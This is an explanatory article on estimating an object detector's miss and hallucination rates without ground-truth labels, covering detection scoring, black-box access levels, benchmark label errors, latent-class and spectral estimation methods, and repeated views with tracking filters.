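# Inferring an object detector's failures from its outputs alone

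## What is an object detector, and what does it mean to treat one as a black box?

An object detector takes an image, or a reading from another sensor such as a laser scanner, and returns a list of the objects in it. Each entry has a box marking where the object is, a class label ("car", "person") and usually a confidence score between 0 and 1. Driverless cars use detectors to find pedestrians, sorting plants to pick out waste on conveyor belts, and growers to count fruit. Detectors make two main kinds of mistake. A miss, or false negative, is an object the detector fails to report. A hallucination is a detection where no such object is present.

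A detector is a black box to anyone who can see its inputs and outputs but not its weights (the numbers a neural network learns in training), its activations (the values it computes between input and output) or its gradients (how strongly the output would respond to a small change in a weight or a pixel). Anyone without that access has to infer the detector's failure rate from images and the lists of boxes it returns for them.

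### From image to final boxes

Most detectors look for a fixed set of classes and treat everything else as background. *What's in the Black Box?* (Miller, Moghadam and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a detector for people and dogs, which treats trees, fences and frisbees as background. The paper also describes how two well-known designs, Faster R-CNN and RetinaNet, turn pixels into boxes. Both networks first convert the image into feature maps, grids of numbers that describe the visual patterns at each place. They then lay a dense grid of boxes of many sizes and shapes over those maps. RetinaNet treats every box as a candidate, which gives 163,206 candidates for a 640 by 480 pixel image. Faster R-CNN has an extra stage that selects 1,000 of the more likely ones. Both networks then adjust the edges of each candidate and give it a score for every class.

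Two filters then cut the candidates down to a short list. The score threshold removes every candidate whose class scores all fall below a set minimum. Non-maximum suppression (NMS) removes duplicates: within each class it sorts the remaining boxes by score, works down from the top, and discards any box that overlaps heavily with a higher-scoring one. Overlap here means intersection over union (IoU), the area two boxes share divided by the area they cover together:

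IoU = area(A ∩ B) / area(A ∪ B)

Two squares 100 pixels wide, offset horizontally by 20 pixels, share 8,000 square pixels and together cover 12,000, so their IoU is 0.67. NMS typically discards a box at an IoU above 0.5. Either filter can discard a correct box. NMS can do so, for instance, when two people stand so close together that their boxes look like duplicates.

Some newer detectors skip NMS. *Ultralytics YOLO26* (Jocher, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) describes a release in the widely used YOLO family that is trained to produce one box per object. By default, it returns at most 300 detections without using NMS. An optional second path produces 8,400 candidates, applies NMS and is usually slightly more accurate.

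### Scoring one frame by hand

To grade a detector, an evaluator compares its boxes with the ground truth, a record (usually made by human annotators) of which objects are present and where. Asad, Gautam and colleagues (2026) state the usual matching rule in *A Comparative Study of Modern Object Detectors for Robust Apple Detection*. The evaluator sorts the detections by confidence and pairs each in turn with the unmatched object it overlaps most. If the IoU is at least 0.5, the detection is a true positive; otherwise, it is a false positive. Any object left unmatched is a false negative.

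Suppose a street camera's frame contains four cars, one of them half behind a hedge, and a detector returns four boxes labelled "car":

| Detection | Confidence | Best IoU with an unmatched car | Verdict | Precision so far | Recall so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 | 0.88 | match | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| B | 0.85 | 0.71 | match | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| C | 0.60 | 0.00 (a shadow) | hallucination | 0.67 | 0.50 |
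| D | 0.40 | 0.56 | match | 0.75 | 0.75 |

The car behind the hedge has no box, so it is a miss. Precision is the share of detections that are right, TP / (TP + FP), here 3/4. Recall is the share of objects found, TP / (TP + FN), also 3/4. The miss rate is one minus recall, or 1/4.

These figures depend on the evaluator's choices. Raising the score threshold to 0.7 removes the hallucination but also the correct box D, so precision rises to 1 and recall falls to 1/2. If the evaluator instead keeps all four boxes but requires an IoU of 0.75, only A still matches, leaving three false positives and three false negatives. Two of those false positives, B and D, sit on real cars, so a hallucination is only one kind of false positive.

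Average precision (AP) summarises precision and recall across all score thresholds. It is the area under the curve of precision against recall, where the precision at each point is the highest available at that recall or above. For the frame above, precision is 1 up to a recall of 0.5, then 0.75 up to a recall of 0.75. The last quarter of the recall range adds nothing, since the detector misses the car behind the hedge at every threshold. The AP is 0.5 × 1 + 0.25 × 0.75, or about 0.69. Mean average precision (mAP) is the mean of AP over all classes, and benchmarks often average it again over IoU requirements from 0.5 to 0.95. On COCO, a benchmark of everyday photographs with 80 classes, the five sizes of YOLO26 score between 40.9 and 57.5 out of 100.

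A detector with a good mAP can still produce many hallucinations at the score threshold someone actually uses. RT-DETR-L, one of the detectors Asad and colleagues tested on orchard images, had an mAP of 0.95 at an IoU of 0.5. With the score threshold at 0.05, it found 97% of the apples, but its precision was 0.22, which means about 5,000 false boxes on a validation set of 1,511 apples.

Accuracy, the share of all decisions that are right, is not a useful measure here. *A Robust Deep Learning Framework for Prominence Detection through Composite Feature Representations* (2026) explains that annotators do not label the regions that contain nothing, so the number of correct rejections is ambiguous. Hallucinations therefore have no natural denominator, unlike misses. Evaluators can report hallucinations per image or as a share of detections, and these two rates can move in different directions.

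### Levels of access

Observers of a detector differ in how much they can see. From least to most, they may have:

1. The final boxes and their labels.
2. The confidence scores as well, which let them rank the boxes and apply a stricter threshold of their own.
3. The right to submit inputs of their choice, so that they can change an image and watch how the output changes.
4. The candidate boxes from before NMS, including those that the filters would discard.
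5. The activations, gradients and weights.

Some detectors don't return confidence scores. In *WasteBench*, Bekhouche, Zidi and colleagues (2026) tested two vision-language models, which respond to text instructions about an image, as waste detectors. The models returned boxes without scores, so the boxes couldn't be ranked and AP wasn't meaningful. The evaluation had to use precision, recall and F1, the harmonic mean of the first two.

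Final boxes, confidence scores and chosen inputs all count as black-box access, while activations, gradients and weights clearly do not. Candidate boxes are a borderline case. *Black-box Explanation of Object Detectors via Saliency Maps* (Petsiuk, Jain and colleagues, 2020) uses them in D-RISE, a method for finding the parts of an image that matter to a given detection. D-RISE covers random patches of the image, typically in 5,000 patterns, runs the detector on each version, and measures how similar the closest candidate box is to the original detection. It then adds up the patterns, weighting each by that similarity, to produce a heat map. A tester can also draw a box around an object that the detector missed and get a map for that.

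D-RISE needs no weights or gradients, and Petsiuk and colleagues call it a black-box method in a strict sense. They point out that two earlier methods were also called "black-box" although both needed gradients. But D-RISE compares its target with candidate boxes from before the filters, which a commercial service that returns only final boxes does not supply. Whether candidate boxes count as "output" depends on what the supplier includes in the product. The distinction between candidate and final boxes is smaller for a detector like YOLO26, which has no suppression step in its default mode.

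Writers use "grey-box" for different kinds of access. Pitsiorlas, Sourla and Kountouris (2026), in *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access*, note that people often call access to a classifier's scores "gray-box". They also note that people sometimes call access to logits, the raw numbers from which a classifier computes its scores, "white-box" even when the weights are hidden. In *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026), grey-box access includes logits and some activations. Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026), in *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, use the term for a firm that has the logs and settings of a system it runs but not the model's weights. A claim that a method "works in a black-box setting" is unclear unless the author specifies which outputs the method reads.

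### Why an observer might have only outputs

People probably most often treat a detector as a black box because they bought it that way. A firm that buys a camera with a built-in detector, or pays for detection as an online service, gets the detector's boxes but not its weights. Regulators and accident investigators are often in the same position, and Dehghantanha and Homayoun treat them as the typical black-box investigators, since anything deeper requires the cooperation of whoever holds the model. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) found that recent outside audits of large AI models also relied mainly on querying the system and observing its outputs, and *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) still describes that as typical of most third-party evaluations.

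Another reason to treat a detector as a black box is that its provider may change it. Dehghantanha and Homayoun warn that a provider can update a model without notice, after which an investigator can no longer reproduce the behaviour in question. If the provider replaces the network, a monitor built around the old network's activations may stop working. A method that uses only the detector's output boxes can still run, though its earlier estimates of the error rates may no longer hold.

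The internals of many detectors are public. Anyone can download YOLO26, including its weights, so when its users treat it as a black box, they do so for convenience. A method that ignores the internals works on any detector, and Petsiuk and colleagues say the developer time this saves partly makes up for the method's slower running.

### Why nobody can simply count the errors

The calculations for the street scene required knowing where the four cars were, but nobody has that record when a detector is in use. *Run-Time Monitoring of Machine Learning for Robotic Perception* (Rahman, Corke and Dayoub, 2021), a survey of ways to check a robot's vision while it works, starts from this absence of ground truth after deployment. Scores from earlier tests are a doubtful substitute because developers usually draw their training and test images from the same collection, and a working robot encounters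 weather, places and objects that the collection did not contain.

Without the ground truth, the table for the street scene shrinks to four boxes with scores of 0.95, 0.85, 0.60 and 0.40. Nothing in that list shows that C is false and D is true, and C has the higher score. A person who suspects C can check that spot in the image, but the list gives no location to check for the missed car, and it would be the same whether the hedge hid five cars or none.

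Some misses are only partial. Miller and colleagues distinguish silent failures, in which the detector gives no sign of the object, from failures in which it outputs a box with the wrong position or label. A misplaced box is some evidence that something is there, though an observer without ground truth cannot tell that it is misplaced.

The lack of ground truth and the lack of internal access are separate problems. An engineer with labelled test images can count a black box's errors directly. *MetaCOG* (Berke, Azerbayev and colleagues, 2021) presents a model that infers a detector's miss and hallucination rates from repeated views of a scene, and notes that these rates could have been calculated if labels were available. Conversely, a monitor that reads activations on a moving robot has access to the whole network but can still only estimate the detector's errors, because nobody has labelled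 the camera's images.

### Errors in the ground truth

Image labels also contain errors. *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (Penquitt, Klees and colleagues, 2026) provides new annotations for four standard benchmarks: COCO and Pascal VOC, which contain everyday photographs, and KITTI and Cityscapes, which contain street scenes. Paid annotators first marked every point where an object might be. They worked in three rounds, and after the first round they were shown the earlier marks and asked to add what was missing. Other annotators drew the boxes, and at least 11 people then voted on the class of each object.

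| Benchmark | Objects in original labels | Objects after re-annotation | Increase | Clear omissions, as a share of original labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO | 36,781 | 51,487 | 40.0% | 7.3% |
| Pascal VOC | 31,561 | 34,262 | 8.6% | 2.4% |
| KITTI | 39,597 | 63,348 | 60.0% | 2.4% |
| Cityscapes | 62,649 | 65,856 | 5.1% | 3.6% |

The last column counts only missing objects that are at least 40 pixels tall and whose class had a probability of 0.8 or more in the annotators' votes, so it is the fairer measure of outright mistakes. Most of the additions are small, partly hidden or tightly packed. Some reflect a difference of convention, because the new annotators labelled objects inside regions that KITTI's original annotators had set aside as "don't care". Experts who checked a sample of images by eye found that the original labels lacked between 11.1% (Cityscapes) and 41.5% (KITTI) of all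 visible objects. The new labels still lacked between 3.8% and 11.6%.

A detector's score depends on the labels used to grade it. Changing only the labels lowered YOLOv8-L's AP on COCO from 51.7 to 47.8. On KITTI, RT-DETR-L fell from 78.5 to 27.3, while Grounding DINO, which takes its class names as text and was not trained on KITTI's labels, rose from 29.2 to 39.4. Penquitt and colleagues describe the ranking of detectors as largely stable, which is fair for COCO and Pascal VOC, but on KITTI Grounding DINO moved from fourth to first out of six.

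Some detections that a benchmark counts as hallucinations are caused by errors in its labels. Penquitt and colleagues took the Grounding DINO detections that the original labels marked as false, ranked them by confidence, and checked them against the new annotations. Above the best confidence cut-off, 38% of these false positives on COCO and 57% on KITTI pointed to a real labelling error, most often an object that the annotators had missed. Across all confidence levels the share was only about 2%, so the vast majority of low-scoring false positives were the detector's mistakes. The waste benchmarks have the same flaw. In two of the six datasets that Bekhouche and colleagues combined, annotators could leave similar material in the background unlabelled, and a detector that found it was penalized. If an output-only estimate of the hallucination rate is lower than the benchmark's count, the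 benchmark may therefore be the one that is wrong.

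## How can error rates be estimated when the true objects are unknown?

Without ground truth, we can still count how often a detector reports an object. Whether that count is enough to estimate the error rates depends on how many independent reports we have of each place.

### One look at each place

For example, a fixed camera might watch a large car park with marked bays, where a share π of the bays hold a car. When a bay holds a car, the detector reports it with probability p, so the miss rate is 1 − p. When a bay is empty, the detector hallucinates a car with probability f. Hallucination rates usually lack a denominator, but here it is the number of empty bays.

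If the detector looks once at each bay, the share of bays in which it reports a car is

q = πp + (1 − π)f

Suppose q is 0.45. Half the bays could be full, with the detector finding 80% of the cars and hallucinating in 10% of the empty bays. The detector could also be making no mistakes, with 45% of the bays full, or the car park could be empty and every detection a hallucination. There is one equation and three unknowns, and collecting more images only makes the estimate of q more precise. A quantity is identifiable if, given the assumptions, only one value of it could have produced the distribution of the observed data. After one look, none of π, p and f is identifiable.

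### Three looks at each place

Now let the detector look at each bay three times while the cars stay where they are. Assume that its errors are independent from one look to the next, so that missing a car once does not make it more likely to miss the same car again. (The three looks need different images, because most detectors return the same boxes whenever they receive the same image.) The chance of k detections in three looks is

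P(k) = C(3, k) × [π pᵏ(1 − p)³⁻ᵏ + (1 − π) fᵏ(1 − f)³⁻ᵏ]

where C(3, k) is the number of ways to choose k looks out of three. With π = 0.5, p = 0.8 and f = 0.1, the chances of 0, 1, 2 and 3 detections are 0.3685, 0.1695, 0.2055 and 0.2565.

An observer who knows only those four frequencies can work backwards. They give the chance that any one look yields a detection (m₁), that two given looks both do (m₂), and that all three do (m₃):

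- m₁ = (0.1695 + 2 × 0.2055 + 3 × 0.2565) / 3 = 0.45
- m₂ = 0.2055 / 3 + 0.2565 = 0.325
- m₃ = 0.2565

Each of these equals πpᵏ + (1 − π)fᵏ for k = 1, 2 or 3, so there are now three equations for the three unknowns. To solve them, write s for p + f and t for pf. Both p and f satisfy x² = sx − t, and it follows that m₂ = s·m₁ − t and m₃ = s·m₂ − t·m₁. Eliminating t gives

s = (m₃ − m₁m₂) / (m₂ − m₁²) = 0.11025 / 0.1225 = 0.9

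and then t = 0.08. The solutions of x² − 0.9x + 0.08 = 0 are 0.8 and 0.1, which are p and f. Finally, π = (0.45 − 0.1) / (0.8 − 0.1) = 0.5. The observer has recovered a miss rate of 20% and a hallucination rate of 10% without learning which bays were full.

The denominator in the formula for s equals π(1 − π)(p − f)². It is zero if the bays are all full or all empty, or if the detector reports cars equally often in full and empty bays. Near those cases, small random variations in the counts cause large errors in the estimates.

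Two looks are too few because they supply m₁ and m₂ but not m₃. The following three detectors produce exactly the same results over two looks:

| | Share of bays full | Miss rate | Hallucination rate | Both of two looks detect | All of three looks detect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The true case | 50% | 20% | 10% | 0.325 | 0.257 |
| No hallucinations | 62% | 28% | 0% | 0.325 | 0.235 |
| No misses | 29% | 0% | 23% | 0.325 | 0.297 |

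After two looks, the miss rate could be anything from 0 to 28%. Only the third look separates the cases.

The quadratic gives two numbers, 0.8 and 0.1, but the data can't show which of them is p, however many looks there are. *Generalized Site Occupancy Models Allowing for False Positive and False Negative Errors* (Royle and Link, 2006) gives an example from wildlife surveys. Suppose a species lives at 80% of sites, and observers record it on 70% of visits to those sites and on 40% of visits to the others. The records would look the same if it lived at 20% of sites, with a detection rate of 40% and a false detection rate of 70%. Royle and Link resolve this by assuming that p is larger than f. This assumption is reasonable for any detector worth using, but the data can't confirm it.

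### Evidence from bird surveys

Ecologists face a version of the car-park problem when they visit the same sites repeatedly to find out where a species lives, because they sometimes overlook it or mistake another species for it. Earlier models of site occupancy allowed for missed animals but not for false detections, so they treated a single record as proof that the species was present. This assumption quickly becomes less reliable as the number of visits grows. If f is the chance of a false detection on one visit to an empty site, the chance of at least one in T visits is 1 − (1 − f)ᵀ. For f = 0.1, that is 27% after three visits and 69% after eleven.

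Royle and Link simulated surveys with five visits per site and a true occupancy of 60%. With a detection rate of 60% and a false detection rate of only 5%, the older model estimated occupancy at about 70%. Estimates from their own model, the one in the car-park example, averaged 60%, but they were less precise when observers made more errors. With 100 sites, a detection rate of 80% and a false detection rate of 5%, the estimates had a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. When the detection rate fell to 40% and the false detection rate rose to 10%, the standard deviation was 21 points, too large for the estimates to be of much use.

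They also fitted both models to a bird survey with 50 stops, each visited 11 times in about a month. Observers had recorded ovenbirds at least once at 84% of the stops. The older model, which counts every recorded detection as real, gave a detection rate of 53%. The new model estimated occupancy at 42.5%, with a detection rate of 83% and a false detection rate of 16.5%, and it fitted the data far better.

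Royle and Link doubted this result because ovenbirds have a distinctive call that a trained observer is unlikely to mistake. They suggested instead that nearly every stop had ovenbirds, but that the birds were easy to detect at some stops and hard at others. Every possible set of records has the same probability under both explanations, so no statistical analysis of the records can distinguish them.

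Suppose every bay in the car park is full and the detector makes no false detections, but it finds cars in the near half 80% of the time and in the far half only 10%. The four frequencies would be the same as before. The three-look solution therefore also requires all the objects to be about equally easy to detect, which is rarely true of real images. An observer who knows where the detections are could at least compare near bays with far ones.

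### Two detectors and no hallucinations

A second detector can take the place of a second look. Suppose detector A finds 80 objects in a set of images, detector B finds 70, and 56 of these are the same objects. If the two detectors miss objects independently, A's success on the objects B found is a fair test of A in general. A found 56 of B's 70, so its recall is 80%, and the total number of objects is

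N = 80 × 70 / 56 = 100

By the same reasoning, B's recall is 56/80, or 70%. Together the detectors found 80 + 70 − 56 = 94 of the estimated 100 objects, so about six have no box from either. This is the capture–recapture estimate, which ecologists use to count animals by marking one catch and seeing how many marked animals turn up in a second. *Estimation of Test Error Rates, Disease Prevalence and Relative Risk* (Walter and Irwig, 1988), a review of such methods in medicine, lists a version for counting disease cases from two screening tests.

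The estimate assumes that neither detector hallucinates. If each detector also returns 10 hallucinations, all in different places, A has 90 detections and B has 80, but they still share only 56. The formula then gives 129 objects instead of 100, and the observer would conclude that A's recall is 70% instead of 80%. If both detectors tend to miss the same objects, those objects are undercounted, so the estimated total is too low and the estimated recall too high.

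A third detector allows a weaker assumption about hallucinations. If independent detectors rarely hallucinate in the same spot, nearly all of the 56 shared detections are real objects. If detector C finds 42 of those 56, its recall is about 75%, no matter how many hallucinations each detector produces alone.

### Two detectors and two kinds of scene

Hui and Walter (1980), in *Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests*, found a way to estimate error rates from only two tests, even when each test can give both false positives and false negatives. Two yes-or-no tests on the same person have four possible joint outcomes. The shares of people with each outcome must add up to one, so only three of the shares can vary freely. There are five unknowns: a false positive rate and a false negative rate for each test, and the share of people who have the disease. If each test's error rates are the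 same in a second group of people, that group adds three free shares but only one unknown, its own share of diseased people, for a total of six free shares and six unknowns.

The second group has to have a different share of diseased people, or its table would only repeat the first one. Hui and Walter's example compared two skin tests for tuberculosis, the Mantoux and the newer Tine test, in a school district and a sanatorium:

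| Result | School district | Sanatorium |
|---|---|---|
| Both positive | 14 | 887 |
| Only Mantoux positive | 4 | 31 |
| Only Tine positive | 9 | 37 |
| Both negative | 528 | 367 |

From these eight counts, they estimated that 2.7% of the schoolchildren and 71.7% of the sanatorium's patients were infected. The estimated false negative rates were 3.4% for the Mantoux test and 3.1% for the Tine test, and the estimated false positive rates were 0.7% and 1.6%. Laboratory cultures had proved the disease in 362 of the sanatorium's patients, so the false negative rates could be checked directly. Among these patients, the rates were 3.0% and 3.3%, well within the margin of error. The cultures could not be used to check the false positive rates.

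Hui and Walter's design requires conditional independence, meaning that, given the truth, whether one test errs is unrelated to whether the other does. They thought this reasonable for tests with unrelated bases, such as an X-ray and a blood test. It is less obviously reasonable for two skin tests, though here the cultures suggest that the assumption did little harm to the estimated false negative rates. The design has the same present/absent ambiguity as the three-look solution, and Hui and Walter resolve it in the same way, by assuming that the standard test is better than guessing.

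For detectors, the two groups could be images from a busy road and a quiet one, but error rates probably differ between them because cars on a busy road hide one another more often. Walter and Irwig raise a similar concern about mammograms, where error rates may vary with a woman's age because breast tissue changes.

In *Online Performance Estimation with Unlabeled Data*, Slote and Lee (2024) tried the Hui–Walter method on machine-learning classifiers, with mixed results. In each experiment, they trained two classifiers on different columns of the data. For breast tumours, they split the cases into two groups by clustering. For US census records, they split people into men and women, and the classifiers predicted whether each person earned over $50,000 a year.

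| Data | Classifier | False positive rate, estimated (true) | False negative rate, estimated (true) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast tumours | Random forest | 4.4% (3.1%) | 31.0% (21.1%) |
| Breast tumours | Support vector | 10.1% (13.2%) | 45.3% (45.1%) |
| Census | Logistic regression | 0.8% (5.8%) | 39.2% (55.4%) |
| Census | Random forest | 1.0% (9.4%) | 20.7% (47.7%) |

The estimates are good enough to be useful on the tumour data, but not on the census data. There, the estimated false positive rates are seven to nine times too low, and the 95% intervals for all four error rates exclude the true values. Someone without labels would have seen only narrow intervals around the wrong numbers. Slote and Lee do not identify the cause. The classifiers may have made the same mistakes about the same people, or their error rates may have differed between men and women.

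For an observer who has only one black-box detector, Evans (2022), in *Confusion Matrices and Accuracy Statistics for Binary Classifiers Using Unlabeled Data*, suggests training a second classifier that works on different principles. Evans also shows how to estimate error rates from a single set of data by starting from prior estimates, for instance from old labelled tests. With five unknowns and only three free cells, however, the result depends partly on those prior estimates, and the observer may no longer trust the old tests.

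### Three or more detectors

With enough detectors, a second kind of scene becomes unnecessary. For R detectors that each answer yes or no about the same places, there are 2R + 1 unknowns and 2ᴿ − 1 free cells:

| Detectors | Unknowns | Free cells |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1 |
| 2 | 5 | 3 |
| 3 | 7 | 7 |
| 4 | 9 | 15 |
| 5 | 11 | 31 |

At least three detectors are needed, as Walter and Irwig point out, but three leave no degrees of freedom for checking the assumptions. Four detectors leave six degrees of freedom, which an analyst can use to test how well the model fits.

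In Walter and Irwig's example, three radiologists each examined the chest X-rays of 1,692 men from asbestos mines and mills for thickening of the lining around the lungs. All three saw it in 34 men, and none saw it in 1,513. The estimated false positive rates were between 1.0% and 3.5%. The estimated miss rates were 24%, 36% and 25%, with standard errors of 11 to 17 percentage points. The miss rates are so uncertain because, by the model's estimate, only about 90 men had the thickening. A detector's miss rate will be just as hard to estimate if the objects that matter are rare, even if there are many images of empty road.

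Taking the majority opinion as the truth would have given the three radiologists miss rates of only 15%, 25% and 16%. A majority vote understates miss rates because a man whom only one radiologist marked as affected counts as healthy. If he is in fact affected, the other two radiologists' misses are not counted.

The usual way to fit such a model is to start from the majority's answers, calculate each observer's error rates from them, use those rates to improve the guesses about the truth, and repeat until the numbers settle. This procedure can settle on a wrong answer if it starts in a bad place. Parisi, Strino and colleagues (2013), in *Ranking and combining multiple predictors without labeled data*, took a more direct route through the covariances between classifiers, which measure how much more often two classifiers say "yes" together than they would by chance. Write dᵢ for pᵢ − fᵢ, the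 difference between classifier i's detection rate and its false detection rate. If errors are independent given the truth, and "yes" counts as 1 and "no" as 0, the covariance between classifiers i and j is

cᵢⱼ = π(1 − π) dᵢ dⱼ

Suppose that 20% of the bays in the car park are full, and that three detectors find 90%, 80% and 70% of the cars and each report a car in 10% of the empty bays. Then d is 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, and the covariances are c₁₂ = 0.0896, c₁₃ = 0.0768 and c₂₃ = 0.0672. An observer who sees only the covariances can calculate √(c₁₂c₁₃/c₂₃) = 0.32 for the first detector, and similarly 0.28 and 0.24 for the others. Each result is the detector's d multiplied by √(π(1 − π)), an unknown factor that is the same for all three, so the observer can rank the detectors by d but can't calculate their error rates.

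In *Estimating the Accuracies of Multiple Classifiers Without Labeled Data*, Jaffe, Nadler and Kluger (2014) found the missing factor from the covariance of three classifiers, which equals π(1 − π)(1 − 2π)d₁d₂d₃. In the example, this is 0.0323. Dividing it by 0.32 × 0.28 × 0.24 gives (1 − 2π)/√(π(1 − π)) = 1.5, so π = 0.2. The missing factor, √(π(1 − π)), is therefore 0.4, and d₁ is 0.32/0.4 = 0.8. The first detector reports a car in 26% of bays, so f₁ = 0.26 − 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.1 and p₁ = 0.9. With more than three classifiers, estimates from different pairs never agree perfectly in a finite sample, so the method fits all the pairs using the leading eigenvector of the covariance matrix. This is why it is called spectral.

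Jaffe and colleagues assume that the cases are independent random samples, that any three classifiers err independently given the truth, and that more than half of the classifiers are better than random. Under these assumptions, the estimation error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n for n unlabelled cases, so halving the error takes four times as many cases. Simulations with ten classifiers matched this rate. On real data, including 19,000 recordings of gamma rays and background particles, using the estimated error rates to weight the classifiers' votes was more accurate than a simple majority vote. This is only indirect evidence that the estimates are accurate, since rough weights can also improve a vote.

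The method works best for yes-or-no questions. With several classes, it can estimate how often a classifier recognises each class. However, Jaffe and colleagues proved that the covariances between pairs of classifiers do not, in general, determine which classes a classifier confuses with each other. Estimating those confusions requires the full pattern of answers from three or more classifiers.

### Adding logical constraints

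The methods so far rely on agreement between classifiers that answer the same question. *Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data* (Platanios, Poon and colleagues, 2017) also uses logical relations between different questions. Nothing is both a city and an animal, so if one classifier labels a phrase as a city and another labels it as an animal, at least one of them is wrong. Likewise, if a classifier labels a phrase as a cat but not as an animal, at least one of those two answers is wrong.

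Platanios and colleagues treat the true labels and each classifier's error rate as unknown numbers between 0 and 1. They then write weighted rules, such as "if this classifier is not in error, its answer is the truth" and "if the phrase is truly a city, a classifier that accepts it as an animal is in error". A program searches for the values that break the rules least. Without constraints between classes, reversing every label and every error rate would satisfy the main rules equally well, so they add a weak rule that classifiers tend to be right.

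The method was tested on four datasets. Three involve sorting noun phrases into categories, and the fourth involves matching brain scans to passages of a story. Only two of the datasets, NELL-7 and NELL-11, have logical constraints.

| Data | Classifiers | Deviation from true error rates | Same, using majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| NELL-7 | 6 | 0.152 | 0.238 |
| NELL-11 | 6 | 0.180 | 0.303 |
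| uNELL | 4 | 0.0037 | 0.0047 |
| uBRAIN | 11 | 0.038 | 0.057 |

Platanios and colleagues describe their estimates as within a few percent of the true accuracy, but they report mean deviations of 0.152 and 0.180 for the two NELL sets with constraints. Although they call the measure a mean, they define it as a sum over the classifiers. The two figures are probably sums, because the same measure gives values as high as 12 for rankings of the six classifiers, and an average error in rank could not exceed 3. If so, the error on those two sets is about 2.5 to 3 percentage points per classifier, which is consistent with their description. If the figures are averages, the error is 15 to 18 points.

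The method estimates a single error rate for each classifier and does not separate misses from hallucinations. This is a serious limitation for a detector. If 99% of places are empty, a detector that never reports anything has an error rate of only 1%, even though it misses every object.

### From yes-or-no answers to boxes

All these methods need a list of places or cases, with a yes or no from each observer for each one. Detectors return boxes instead, and different detectors draw different boxes around the same object, so someone has to decide which boxes refer to the same object before the formulas apply.

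Errors in matching detections look like detector errors. In the capture–recapture example, A and B shared 56 objects. If the matching rule requires too much overlap and misses six of those pairs, the shared count falls to 50, the estimated total rises from 100 to 112, and A's estimated recall falls from 80% to 71%. If the rule is too loose and adds four false pairs, each joining detections of different objects, the estimated total falls to 93.

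An alternative to comparing individual boxes is to ask whether a particular area contains anything. *Absicherung der Umfeldwahrnehmung von hoch- und vollautomatisierten Fahrzeugen* (Berk, Schubert and colleagues, 2018), a paper on proving the reliability of automated vehicles' sensors, defines detection and false-alarm probabilities this way. A limited area around the car either contains at least one object or contains none, and the sensor either reports something there or does not. All sensors can then be compared on the same areas, including those where none of them reported anything. But the results depend on the size of the area. If it is large enough to hold three pedestrians, a sensor that finds only one of them is counted as correct, and its two misses are not recorded. If it is very small, a slightly misplaced box lands in the wrong area and counts as two errors, a miss and a false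 alarm.

Carmakers have a strong reason to try this. Berk and colleagues calculate that it would take about two billion hours of test driving without a fatal accident to show that the rate of such accidents is below a hypothetical target of one per billion hours. If sensors' errors could be estimated by comparing their outputs, ordinary cars with human drivers could collect the data, and nobody would have to label it. *Reliability Assessment of Safety-Critical Sensor Information* (Berk, Schubert and colleagues, 2019) uses only such comparisons to estimate sensors' error rates and the dependence between their errors. On synthetic data, the estimates were correct when the statistical model of the errors was adequate. The paper describes checking the model's adequacy without ground truth as the main challenge.

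Members of the group then developed the missing method for converting boxes into yes-or-no answers. *Associating sensor data and reference truth labels* (Kryda, Qiu and colleagues, 2021) tracks each sensor's objects over time, groups tracks that lie close together, and converts each group into a record of which sensors detected it. *Redundant Sensor-Based Perception Sensor Reliability Estimation from Field Tests without Reference Truth* (Kryda, Qiu and colleagues, 2023) applies a similar sequence to object data derived from recordings by Waymo, the driverless-car company. Some of the estimates came close to the sensors' true reliability, but they were not robust to changes in the method's parameters. In a field test without ground truth, an engineer would have no direct way to tell which settings gave the right answer.

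## How can misses and hallucinations be learned from repeated views of a scene?

The car-park method needs at least three views of each place, and a video camera supplies many more. These views can be compared because of object permanence, the principle that objects continue to exist when out of sight. A chair that a detector reports from one corner of a room should still be there when the camera reaches the next corner. If the detector never reports it again, even with a clear view of the spot, the first report was probably a hallucination. If the detector reports the chair in nine views out of ten, the tenth was probably a miss.

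Many detectors don't use this principle because they process each frame separately. *Object Permanence in Object Detection Leveraging Temporal Priors at Inference Time* (2022) gives the example of a pedestrian who disappears behind a pole. A single-frame detector loses the pedestrian, though anyone watching the video would know the person was still there. Traub, Becker and colleagues wrote in *Learning Object Permanence from Videos via Latent Imaginations* (2023) that infants show knowledge of object permanence from two months of age, but that deep-learning systems still largely failed at it.

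How strongly a missing detection counts as evidence depends on the detector's error rates. The car park detector finds an object in 80% of views and hallucinates one at an empty spot in 10%. Suppose half the spots hold an object. If the detector reports an object at a spot in only one of five views, there is a 2% chance that the object is real. That chance rises to 99.9% if the detector reports it in four of the five.

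Without ground truth, an observer knows neither the error rates nor which objects are real, so a method has to estimate both together. It also has to work out where each object should appear in each image. This is trivial with marked bays and a fixed camera, but when the camera or the objects move, the method has to determine whether an object should have been visible before treating a missing detection as evidence of an error.

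### Tracking filters that estimate clutter

Engineers who track aircraft by radar face the same problem and call false detections clutter. A tracking filter is a program that keeps a list of objects with their estimated positions and velocities. For each new frame, it predicts where each object should appear and compares the predictions with the detections. It then decides which detections belong to known objects, which belong to new ones and which are clutter.

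These decisions depend on the error rates. Punchihewa, Vo and colleagues (2017), in *Multiple Object Tracking in Unknown Backgrounds with Labeled Random Finite Sets*, start from a standard filter that gives each possible match between an object x and a detection z the weight

P_D × g(z | x) / κ

Here P_D is the detection probability (one minus the miss rate), g(z | x) is how likely an object at x is to produce a detection at z, and κ is the expected number of false detections per unit of area. The alternative, that the detector missed the object, has weight 1 − P_D. If the user sets κ to twice its true value, every match gets half the weight it should, and the filter tends to treat real objects as clutter. In one street video from KITTI, the filter missed several objects when the false-detection rate was set to 60 per frame, but found them with a more accurate rate.

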